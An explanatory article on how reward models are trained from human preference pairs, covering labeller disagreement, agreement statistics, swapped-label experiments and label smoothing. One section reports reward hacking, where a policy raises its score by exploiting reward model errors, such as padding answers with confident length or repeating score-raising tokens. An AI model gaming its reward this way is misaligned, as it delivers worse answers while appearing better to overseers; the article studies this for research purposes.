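# Inconsistent human preferences in reward model training, and why ensembles and weight-averaged models respond to them differently

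## How human choices become a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how good people would judge the response to be. AI developers use reward models to train the language models behind chat assistants. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can look at two answers and pick the better one. Developers therefore collect many thousands of these choices, fit a reward model to them, and adjust a language model so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is now one of several stages in making a large model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares it with a newer kind of training that uses problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and describes RLHF as the method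 for qualities that no program can check, such as tone and style.

The person who makes the choice is called a labeller, though sometimes another AI model does this job. Labellers disagree with each other and make mistakes, so a reward model learns from data that partly contradicts itself.

### From a labeller's choice to a score

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, which is a convenient case to follow because the task is so small. One of the posts reproduced in the paper comes from a twenty-year-old man who wants tips for his first ever date, at the beach the next day.

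Work on such a task begins with a pretrained language model, a network whose parameters, or weights, developers have tuned on a vast body of text until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well. A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert notes that it may follow a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. So the developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, here Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters themselves. This second stage is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and a saved state of the model from it is an SFT checkpoint. The checkpoint is the starting point for both the reward model and the policy, which is the language model that will eventually produce the summaries.

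Stiennon and colleagues sampled several summaries of each post and sent them to labellers in pairs. For the beach post, one summary mentions a date with a girl the writer met a few days ago and his question about what to bring. Another mentions that this is his first date ever, that the two will cycle there and that he is nervous. If a labeller picks the second, the post, the two summaries and a mark on the preferred one form a preference pair, which does not record why the labeller chose it. The team released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons.

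Two years later OpenAI applied the same method to general instructions and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking.

To turn the SFT checkpoint into a reward model, developers replace only the network's last layer. In a language model, that layer converts an internal list of numbers into a probability for every possible next token. The replacement is much smaller. It multiplies the same list by a set of weights and adds up the results to produce a single number. The response's score is the output at its final token, because by then the network has processed the entire response. The standard recipe ignores the outputs at all earlier tokens, according to *Reward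 Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). Stiennon and colleagues gave the new layer random starting weights, so its scores were meaningless until the model was trained on the preference pairs.

### What a gap between two scores means

That training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for data from paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for the score of response B to the same prompt. Then

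P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, so a response that leads by 2.2 has odds of about 9 to 1 (e^2.2 ≈ 9) and should win about nine comparisons out of ten. The model is a convenient approximation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that it does not assume human values really come on a single scale.

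To fit the scores to the labellers' choices, developers minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores predict the labels. For one pair it is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the reward model scores the preferred summary 2.2 higher than the other, the loss is about 0.1. If the label is reversed and the scores stay the same, the loss is about 2.3, more than twenty times as much. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

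A reward model can represent some disagreement among labellers correctly. If nine labellers in ten prefer A, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is about 2.2, which matches that split. But when a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whether the label is right or wrong. A large enough network can lower its loss by memorisation, which means fitting the label of a particular pair without learning anything that holds for new pairs. Ouyang and colleagues saw a version of this when they shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset. Each response appeared in several separate updates, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in one update fixed the problem.

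Most developers still make only one pass over the data, for the same reason. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) has 72 billion parameters, many times more than OpenAI's early ones, but the method is much the same as in 2020. It uses human preference pairs, a linear output layer and the Bradley–Terry loss. Its developers tried longer training and found that one pass worked best.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the absolute level of a score is arbitrary. Adding 5 to the score of every response to the beach post leaves every predicted preference the same. The added amount can differ from prompt to prompt, because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore does not show that the first response is better. Developers often fix the level by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted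 their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

### Two uses of the score

The simpler use is best-of-N selection, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The other use is reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. After many rounds, the policy produces the kind of response that best-of-N selection would have picked, without having to generate several and choose among them.

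Both methods move the policy away from where it started, and researchers measure how far with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take a response that the policy now gives, work out how many times likelier it has become than it was at the start, and take the logarithm; the KL divergence is the average of that quantity over the policy's responses. For best-of-N the usual formula is log N − (N − 1)/N, which comes to 1.2 for N = 8 and only 5.9 for N = 1,000. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit and can go much further. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the score during training:

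reward = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy being trained and π_SFT the SFT checkpoint from which it started. A response that is a hundred times more likely under π than under π_SFT loses 4.6β points. The developer sets β, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to π_SFT. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty because it discourages the policy from collapsing into one kind of response and keeps the responses similar to those on which the reward model was trained. Lambert reports that most RLHF systems use some form of this penalty as of 2026.

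### Reward hacking, and why small errors grow

The second of those reasons is related to the method's main weakness, reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of giving better responses. Lambert's examples include giving long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones and repeating rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

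Measuring the effect with human judges is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the labellers with a large reward model and treated its "gold" score as the truth. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs, and most of those labels were used to train smaller reward models, against which policies were then optimised. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. For best-of-N, the gain in gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance.

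Every label in this experiment was correct, because the response with the higher gold score was always labeled as preferred. So reward hacking can occur without inconsistent labels. Even with correct labels, a reward model makes errors because its data and capacity are finite, and wrong labels add more errors.

The errors matter so much partly because of selection. Suppose each score equals the true quality of the response plus some independent random error. Picking the response with the highest score then selects partly for quality and partly for errors that raise the score. Gao and colleagues show that when both are normally distributed, the share of any gain in score that reflects real quality is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). If the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of the gain is real; if the variances are equal, half of it is. Under these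 assumptions, true quality still rises with the score, but more slowly.

Gao and colleagues explain the fall by pointing to out-of-distribution data, meaning responses unlike those the reward model trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may score length itself. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the training data, and the reward model keeps giving them higher scores even though the extra length no longer makes them better.

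A reward model error can also affect only a rare response and still come to dominate the output. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses, which the starting model produces with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and the reward model overrates the rare one. Under the KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the overrated response scores one point above the other two. Its share rises from 2% to about 5% with β = 1, but to 75% with β = 0.2. A test of the reward model on typical responses would barely register the error, since it affects one response in fifty. Best-of-N sampling can amplify the same error without any training. Among 100 samples, the rare response has an 87% chance of appearing at least once, and it is selected whenever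 it appears. Nothing in the process has to represent the flaw, as Wahi (2026) observes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, because keeping the highest-scoring response is enough to favor it.

An error's size is therefore a poor guide to its danger. Wahi notes that adding a constant to every score does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies a high score for a bad response as the classic harmful error. It also describes a less obvious one, a middling score for a bad response that the policy already gives often, which can stall training at that response for a while.

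More preference pairs help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a limit on the true gain that grows as the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of pairs. With ten times as many pairs, the KL divergence at which this limit stops growing rises by only about 2.3 units. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 pairs, fitted the predicted dependence on M well, and the fit was only slightly looser when random noise had changed a third of the labels. The KL penalty does not repair a bad score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it acted much like stopping training early, although they warned that this result could depend on their settings.

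In *WARM*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) attribute reward hacking to the policy's drift towards unfamiliar responses and to inconsistent preference labels. A natural response to both problems is to train several reward models on the same preference pairs and combine them, in the hope that their errors differ and partly cancel. A prediction ensemble keeps all the models and averages their scores, while weight averaging averages the models' parameters to produce a single network. Ramé and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly on unfamiliar responses. For wrong labels, however, they claimed that a prediction ensemble "fails to improve robustness to label noise", while weight averaging reduces what the separate models have memorised. If they are right, the way developers combine reward models affects how many of the labellers' mistakes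 carry over into the score, and perhaps into the policy.

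## What counts as inconsistency, and how much of it there is

Conflicting labels enter a dataset for at least five different reasons, and the reward model receives all of them in the same form. Researchers often call all inconsistent labels "label noise", as Ramé and colleagues do, which suggests that every pair has a right label that something has corrupted. That is true when a labeller presses the wrong button, but it poorly describes cases where two people read the same two answers carefully and prefer different ones.

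### Five sources of conflicting labels

The simplest kind of inconsistency is a slip or a misread task. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early Anthropic project in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful response in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The two interfaces looked very similar, so a crowdworker who forgot which task was open would have chosen the wrong response. This produces a swapped label, where the preferred and rejected responses in a pair have changed places.

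A labeller may also take a shortcut and judge by something easier to see than quality, such as length. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of disagreement among labellers, lists fatigue and the wish to maximise pay among the causes of poor labels. Unlike slips, which fall in both directions, a shortcut pushes many labels the same way. If every labeller picks the longer answer without reading it, they all agree, so agreement rates won't reveal the problem.

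Other pairs are near-ties. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million preference pairs and found conversations in which the user asks something vague and both responses ask for clarification in slightly different words. Labelers have almost no basis for choosing between such responses, and neither choice is wrong. A reward model should predict about a 50% chance that each response is preferred, so it should give them nearly equal scores.

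The same person can also answer the same question differently on two occasions. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues in which people contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language-labelling tasks. It is unclear how well that figure applies to comparisons of chatbot responses. The form of the question also matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites evidence that preferences inferred from ratings differ significantly from those inferred from rankings, for both human and AI labellers. Labellers' criteria may also drift over months of work. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by including comparisons between the same two sources of summaries in most batches, and the preference rate stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the group's average preference was stable, but the check would miss individuals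 who changed their minds in opposite directions.

A labeller can contradict themselves by choosing in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores fits all three choices, and the loss is lowest when the three scores are equal. According to Liu and colleagues, circles commonly arise among near-ties and in subjective tasks with several defensible answers. But a circle in pooled data does not prove that any labeller was inconsistent. Suppose one labeller ranks the responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three labellers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Some collection methods also hide circles. InstructGPT's labellers ranked whole sets of responses, and a ranking cannot contain a circle, even if the labeller would have chosen in a circle when comparing pairs.

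Finally, two people may disagree without either making a mistake, because they want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, give the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53. Someone who wants help thinking it over will pick the long one, while someone who wants a quick answer will pick the short one.

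A second, careful look at the pair would distinguish most of these cases. The labeller would correct a slip, and would correct a shortcut if they read the responses this time. On a near-tie, the choice may flip again for no reason. A labeller who chose a response because they wanted a short answer would choose it again.

### A pair labelled 70 to 30

Developers rarely have labellers look at a pair a second time, and they can't distinguish random error from lasting disagreement using the votes alone. Suppose 100 people each label the same pair once, and 70 choose A. It could be that everyone would prefer A on reflection, but each labeller has a 30% chance of picking the wrong response. It could also be that 70% of people have a lasting preference for A, 30% have one for B, and nobody makes a mistake.

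In both cases, a labeller drawn at random chooses A with probability 0.7. The number of votes for A among n different labellers therefore follows the same binomial distribution, so hiring more labellers gives a more precise estimate of the 70% but doesn't explain it. The loss is also lowest at the same score gap, log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. A single label gives even less information, because the pair enters the dataset as a plain win for A or for B, with no sign that anyone would disagree. Single labels are common. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, usually collected one label per comparison so that they could get through more comparisons.

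Collecting several labels per pair at least shows which pairs people disagree on. If disagreement is as common on easy arithmetic as on poems, carelessness is a likely cause; if it clusters on poems, taste is more likely. A majority vote can't distinguish these causes, because three labels produce a majority for A 78% of the time under either one. The vote removes some of the dissent, whether it came from error or from a lasting minority.

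Asking the same people again is more informative because it helps distinguish random error from lasting disagreement between labellers. If each label has an independent 30% chance of error, two labels from one person match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, whereas they always match if the disagreement comes only from lasting differences between people. The second label has to be collected late enough that the labeller does not remember the first answer.

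Recording who gave each label is an easier check, since a person who likes short answers should end up in the minority again on similar pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (the InstructGPT paper) ran a related test. It divided labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the group left out. The models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the excluded group 69.6% of the time, so most of what they learned carried over to new people. But the test would miss a minority spread evenly across all five groups, because every training set would then contain the same mix of tastes.

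Written reasons can also help, if read cautiously. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), labellers justified their choices in writing and a language model sorted the justifications. Only 5.9% mentioned stylistic factors and 1.4% sycophantic ones, such as a response echoing the user's views. These figures are weaker evidence against taste than they seem, because the analysis counted verbosity and complexity separately from style. The instructions had also told labellers to concentrate on substance, which gave people swayed by style some reason not to write it down.

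### What an agreement rate measures

Most published figures are cruder than any of these checks, giving just the share of pairs on which two people chose the same response. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so a rate of 63% is much closer to chance than it sounds. The table gives the figures from the early OpenAI and Anthropic projects already mentioned. The last column rescales each rate so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1.

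| Data | Between whom | Agreement | Above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (2020) | Two labellers | 72% | 0.44 |
| Reddit summaries (2020) | Labeller and researcher | 77% | 0.54 |
| Reddit summaries (2020) | Two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Two training labellers | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Two labellers outside the training group | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic dialogues (2022) | Crowdworker and researcher | About 63% | 0.26 |

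Even after this correction, the same agreement rate can arise in very different situations. InstructGPT's 72.6% would result if every label had an independent 16% chance of being wrong, or if labelers all agreed on 45% of the pairs and guessed on the remaining 55%.

In the summarisation data, the researchers agreed with each other no more often than the labellers did. They wrote the instructions and presumably cared about the results, so carelessness is a poor explanation for most of the disagreement. Their agreement also varied with the pair being compared. It was about 65% when both summaries came from the same trained policy, where near-ties should be common, and about 80% when one came from a weaker model and the other from a human. It rose to about 95% in cases the researchers had discussed with each other. Discussion may have exposed misreadings or led people to adopt a common standard,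 and the 95% figure is consistent with either.

Anthropic's figure is low partly because the company chose crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and their conversations with the model, and did not filter them on agreement. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) also suspect that the labels in Anthropic's dataset are noisier than those in some others, based on the behaviour of reward models trained on it.

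Agreement between labellers can shift by several points depending on how developers pose the question. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), labellers who judged helpfulness and safety together agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged the two separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from labellers weighing the two qualities differently. *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, traced early disputes to an overly simple definition of a harmless response, which left it unclear how to treat topics such as gun control. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Better instructions probably cleared up real confusion, but they can also raise agreement by getting labellers to apply the developer's view of gun control instead of their own.

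### Newer datasets with several labels per pair

*HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, collected four human preferences for each pair from native English speakers with university degrees and near-perfect approval records. Even with this careful recruitment, human agreement averaged only 67.0%, and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

For other datasets, researchers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement using the formula (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), where expected agreement depends on how often each answer occurs. When labellers use a graded scale, researchers usually weight each disagreement by the square of its size. The results vary widely. Zhang and colleagues obtained 0.268 for MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four labellers each) and 0.389 for HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five labellers each). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025)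 reports 0.890 for 40,476 samples.

Quality control accounts for part of the range, so the range does not show that labellers have become three times as consistent. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after at least two more people had reviewed each annotation. The original release also left out samples with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues put back for their own analysis. A figure for the released labels therefore measures only the disagreement that remained after cleaning.

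The squared weights also shrink the effect of small disagreements, even when labellers prefer opposite responses. On a scale from −3 to 3, a disagreement between a labeller who finds A slightly better (+1) and one who finds B slightly better (−1) gets only a ninth of the weight of one between +3 and −3. A dataset can therefore have both a high kappa and many split votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists HelpSteer3, along with MultiPref and HelpSteer2, among the datasets where labellers are divided on a substantial share of comparisons.

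### Why labellers diverge

Zhang and colleagues tried to find out why labellers disagree. They called a pair diverging if its labellers disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. These shares are weak evidence of differing tastes, because errors alone can produce frequent disagreement. If each of four labellers had an independent 16% chance of error, about half of all pairs would have at least one dissenter. Pairs on which some labellers significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other are stronger evidence, since near-ties should rarely produce strong preferences on both sides. Such pairs made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

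The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, allowing more than one per pair. Verbosity was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting accounted for 20% and 32%, and ambiguous prompts for 20% and 22%. One such prompt was to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other prints only a command prompt. Errors in the responses, which one labeller may notice and another miss, contributed to 14% and 24% of disagreements. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than labelling errors.

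This is the best evidence available on the question, but it relies on the researchers' judgement of the labellers' motives. When labellers disagree about a long answer, someone reading the pair can see that length was probably involved. It is much harder to tell whether those who chose the long answer wanted the detail or just took length as a sign of effort, and only the latter is a shortcut. The researchers agreed moderately with each other on the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

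*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) distinguishes error from disagreement differently. In its training data, each response has a quality rating (good, normal or bad) in addition to the preference label. An annotation error is a contradiction between the two, such as a preferred response rated normal and a rejected one rated good. Disagreement means that labellers agree on which response is better but not by how much. For example, one labeller might rate the pair good and normal, and another might rate it good and bad. Contradictions made up less than 0.1% of the samples, and the developers removed them.

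That tiny figure does not estimate how often people mislabel pairs. For general-purpose data, GPT-4o supplied the initial quality levels, and swapping the label on two good responses produces no contradiction. The definition of disagreement also excludes cases where two people pick opposite responses, as in the necklace example. It works for cleaning this kind of data, but it leaves most of the conflicts in MultiPref unclassified.

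A comparison by Liu and colleagues gives a better idea of how much plain error there is. They took pairs that people had labelled under a strict protocol, using search engines and AI models to check facts and code. They then had the pairs relabelled in several ways. People working without AI tools matched the verified labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. A language model working alone matched them on 75% and 63%. Taste can explain little of the 19% that people missed on objective pairs. Many of those pairs involved mathematics, code or specialist knowledge, and Liu and colleagues note that labellers are not experts in all of these areas.

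The five-point gap between objective and subjective pairs is surprisingly small, but it probably understates differences in taste because the protocol told labellers which qualities to look for in each pair, and they discarded pairs they could not decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a procedure may miss minority preferences. Their data also differ from the open-ended requests that Zhang and colleagues studied. About three quarters of the pairs counted as objective, and over 70% involved information seeking or coding. A developer with data like these should expect plain mistakes to account for a larger share of the inconsistency than they do in MultiPref.

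## What wrong labels do to a reward model, and how training can correct for them

Suppose that mistakes swap the preferred and rejected responses in a randomly chosen share ε of the preference pairs, regardless of what the responses contain. Real mistakes are less random, but this case has an exact solution, and most experiments on wrong labels create them this way. Random swaps on their own mainly make a reward model less confident, which is a milder effect than one might expect.

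### Random swaps with unlimited data

Let p be the probability that a labeller who makes no mistakes prefers A to B. In the data, A can win because a labeller preferred it and the label stayed as it was, or because a labeller preferred B and a swap reversed the label. So

observed rate for A = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

If p = 0.9 and ε = 0.25 (the swap rate in the experiment behind Ramé and colleagues' claim about weight averaging), the observed rate is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. A reward model that fits these labels exactly scores A higher by log(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.85, whereas with correct labels the difference would be log(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.20.

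Subtracting one half from both sides gives a more useful form:

observed rate − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

When ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so the response that was ahead stays ahead. At one half the labels carry no information, and above one half they reverse the order of the two responses.

Large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones. With ε = 0.25, no response can win more than 75% of its comparisons, so no gap can exceed 1.10, however strong the true preference. If A leads B by 2.20 and B leads C by 2.20, the swapped data imply a gap of 0.85 for each step but only 1.07 between A and C. The two steps add up to 1.69, so no set of scores fits all three gaps. If labellers compare each pair equally often, the best fit makes each step about 0.65 and keeps the order. The order is less reliable for two responses that labellers never compare directly and that are linked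 only by a chain of comparisons with other responses.

The smaller reward gaps don't affect best-of-N selection, which uses only the order of the rewards, but reinforcement learning under a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by 9 if the gap is 2.20 and by 2.3 if it is 0.85. A developer can correct for most of this difference by choosing a smaller β.

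Swaps do more harm when data are finite. They shrink the signal (the distance of each rate from one half) while the randomness of individual labels stays about as large as before. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proved under simplifying assumptions that a developer who corrects for the swaps needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs for the same guarantee. That is 4 times as many at ε = 0.25 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.40. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) also suggests, on theoretical grounds, that swaps make learning harder. It bounds how much true reward a developer gives up by always picking the top-scoring response. If nearly all preferences are far from 50–50, the bound falls almost in proportion to the squared error of the scores. Without that condition, it falls only with the cube root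 of the squared error. Swaps make the condition harder to meet because they push every preference towards 50–50.

### How wrong labels do lasting damage

None of this would make a reward model prefer the worse answer, but memorising swapped labels can. Swapped labels encourage memorisation because the loss is steeper where the model disagrees with the label. Suppose the model scores the better response 2.2 above the worse one. If the label is correct, slightly widening that gap lowers the loss at a rate of about 0.1 per unit. If the label is swapped, slightly narrowing the gap lowers the loss at a rate of about 0.9 per unit. If a quarter of the pairs have swapped labels and all pairs have this gap, the swapped pairs supply three quarters of the total pull on the weights (0.25 × 0.9 against 0.75 × 0.1). A small network can only respond by shrinking its gaps everywhere. A large one can also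 fit the swapped pairs one at a time, using details that happen to identify them, and those details then affect the scores of new responses.

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits for a hundred passes. The larger digit counted as better, so the correct label was always known. With the standard loss, accuracy on new pairs was 89.8% with no labels swapped, 80.8% with 10% swapped and 66.2% with 30% swapped. With unlimited data, a 30% swap rate would not change the learned order, so the drop comes from limited data, and the hundred passes probably made it much worse. The usual single pass therefore also protects against wrong labels.

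Errors that depend on the content can reverse which answer most labels favour, and more data does not fix this. Suppose a share s of the labels comes from people who pick the longer answer without reading, and the rest from careful labellers. When the shorter answer is better and careful labellers choose it with probability p, it wins (1 − s)p of the time. For p = 0.9 the shorter answer stays ahead until s reaches 44%, but for p = 0.6 it falls behind once s passes 17%. If the longer answer is better in half of all pairs, picking it without reading gives the right label half the time, so s = 20% adds wrong labels to only about 10% of the dataset. Yet this is enough to reverse every 60–40 preference for a shorter answer, whereas random swaps would have to affect more than half the labels to do the same.

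Labelling errors that depend on difficulty distort the scores less severely. If labellers err on 5% of easy pairs and 40% of hard ones, a true 90–10 preference produces a score gap of 1.82 on the easy pairs and 0.32 on the hard ones. The order is right in both cases, but reinforcement learning will then reinforce good answers to easy questions much more strongly than good answers to hard ones.

Nishimori and colleagues prove that if labellers err more often when the first response is better than when the second is, the loss is equivalent to one with random swaps at the average rate. The proof depends on the order of presentation being arbitrary, so it suits a labeller who favours whichever response appears on the left. Their motivating example, however, is a labeller who favours GPT-4's answers over those of an older model. The equivalence is doubtful in that case because a reward model can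 detect GPT-4's style in the text, which makes a preference for that style an error that depends on content. They acknowledge that their analysis assumes error rates are the same for every pair, and give similar responses as a case where mistakes are more likely.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Shen and colleagues swapped labels in four public preference datasets, then trained reward models on the altered data, starting from four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels swapped, the reward models kept 78.9% to 95.4% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs, and most kept over 90%. The researchers conclude that all four datasets are extremely tolerant of noise.

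That overstates the case, since guessing already gives 50%. A model that falls from 70% to 63% has kept 90% of its accuracy but lost about a third of its lead over guessing. The worst result came from a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogues, and a loss of that size would take a model from 70% to 55%. The swaps also add to existing mistakes, so if 16% of the original labels were already wrong, swapping a random 30% would bring the total to 36%.

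As the swap rate rose in the same experiments, the predicted probabilities gathered around 0.5, as the formula for random swaps implies. Accuracy doesn't reflect this change, because a prediction of 0.55 for the right response counts as much as one of 0.95. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated labels, calibration error (the average distance between the predicted probabilities and how often the responses really win) fell from 0.183 without swaps to 0.086 with 30% of the labels swapped. It fell because the model trained on the original labels was overconfident and training with swaps happened to lower that confidence, not because the model learned anything useful from the wrong labels.

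In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested heavier corruption on HelpSteer2, whose labels run from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better). With their loss, the model learns how large a gap in reward corresponds to each level. They replaced a share of the labels with random levels and measured accuracy on two benchmarks of response pairs in which the better one is known.

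| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Only some of the corrupted labels reverse a preference. A random draw from seven levels does so three times in seven, so 25% corruption reverses about 11% of the labels and 75% reverses about 32%. This makes the results less remarkable, though a model that scores 0.722 with about a third of its preferences reversed has clearly learned something. When the team instead moved labels by one level in either direction, RewardBench accuracy stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, even with every label moved. That is unsurprising, because a one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but never into the opposite preference.

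The averages also hide a lot of scatter. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the model trained entirely on random labels scored 0.668, higher than the one with half its labels randomised (0.619). The model with every label moved by one level scored 0.881, compared with 0.804 for the model trained on uncorrupted labels. So differences of a few points in such tables may mean very little.

### Whether accuracy is the right test

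Benchmark accuracy records only which of two responses scores higher. Narrowly misjudging a near-tie counts the same as scoring a terrible answer far above a good one, although a policy gains much more by exploiting the second error. Afsharrad and colleagues measured the size of such errors on RewardBench for two models trained on the same data. The model trained with the standard loss made 433 errors, scoring the wrong response higher by 3.8 points on average and by as much as 20. The model trained with their own loss made 282 errors, with an average gap of 0.5 points and none much above 2.5. Part of this difference may be due to scale, since one model's scores may be smaller throughout. A fair comparison would divide each error by the model's typical gap between two responses' scores.

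Benchmarks also tend to miss errors on rare responses, which optimisation can amplify. Chowdhury and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels more directly by training a policy to write movie reviews. A GPT-2 model continued the opening words of a review, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was higher for positive reviews. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, swapped 40% of the labels, trained a reward model and optimised the policy against it. The policy's average true reward was 0.78, compared with 0.99 when the labels were correct. The swap rate was extreme and the task very simple, but the experiment measured a loss in the policy's output, which the reward model's accuracy alone cannot establish.

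### How many labels look wrong in real datasets

Researchers who correct for wrong labels need to estimate how many there are. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran five datasets through Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that disagree with a classifier's confident predictions. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in Anthropic's dialogues and 47.8% in SHP, whose preferences come from Reddit.

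The two high figures probably greatly overestimate the share of labelling mistakes. The paper treats each response separately, as good or bad, instead of comparing two responses. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF contain ratings that suit this treatment. Anthropic's dataset records only which of two responses was preferred, so a decent response is labelled bad if it was compared with a better one, and a classifier that sees it alone will label it good. A flagged share near 50%, as for SHP, may mean only that the classifier could not predict the labels.

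Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give a second estimate for Anthropic's dialogues in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They compared whole pairs and found that about 25% of the labels contradicted the average prediction of ten reward models. That is still a large share, though some of these labels will reflect near-ties and differences in taste.

### Smoothing the labels

The simplest correction is label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain. Write L(preferred, rejected) for the ordinary loss and L(rejected, preferred) for the loss the pair would have with the opposite label. The smoothed loss is

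(1 − α) L(preferred, rejected) + α L(rejected, preferred),

where the developer chooses α. The best gap for a pair with a single label is now log((1 − α)/α), which is 2.2 for α = 0.1, and anything wider makes the loss worse. A swapped pair still pulls in the wrong direction, but only up to that limit.

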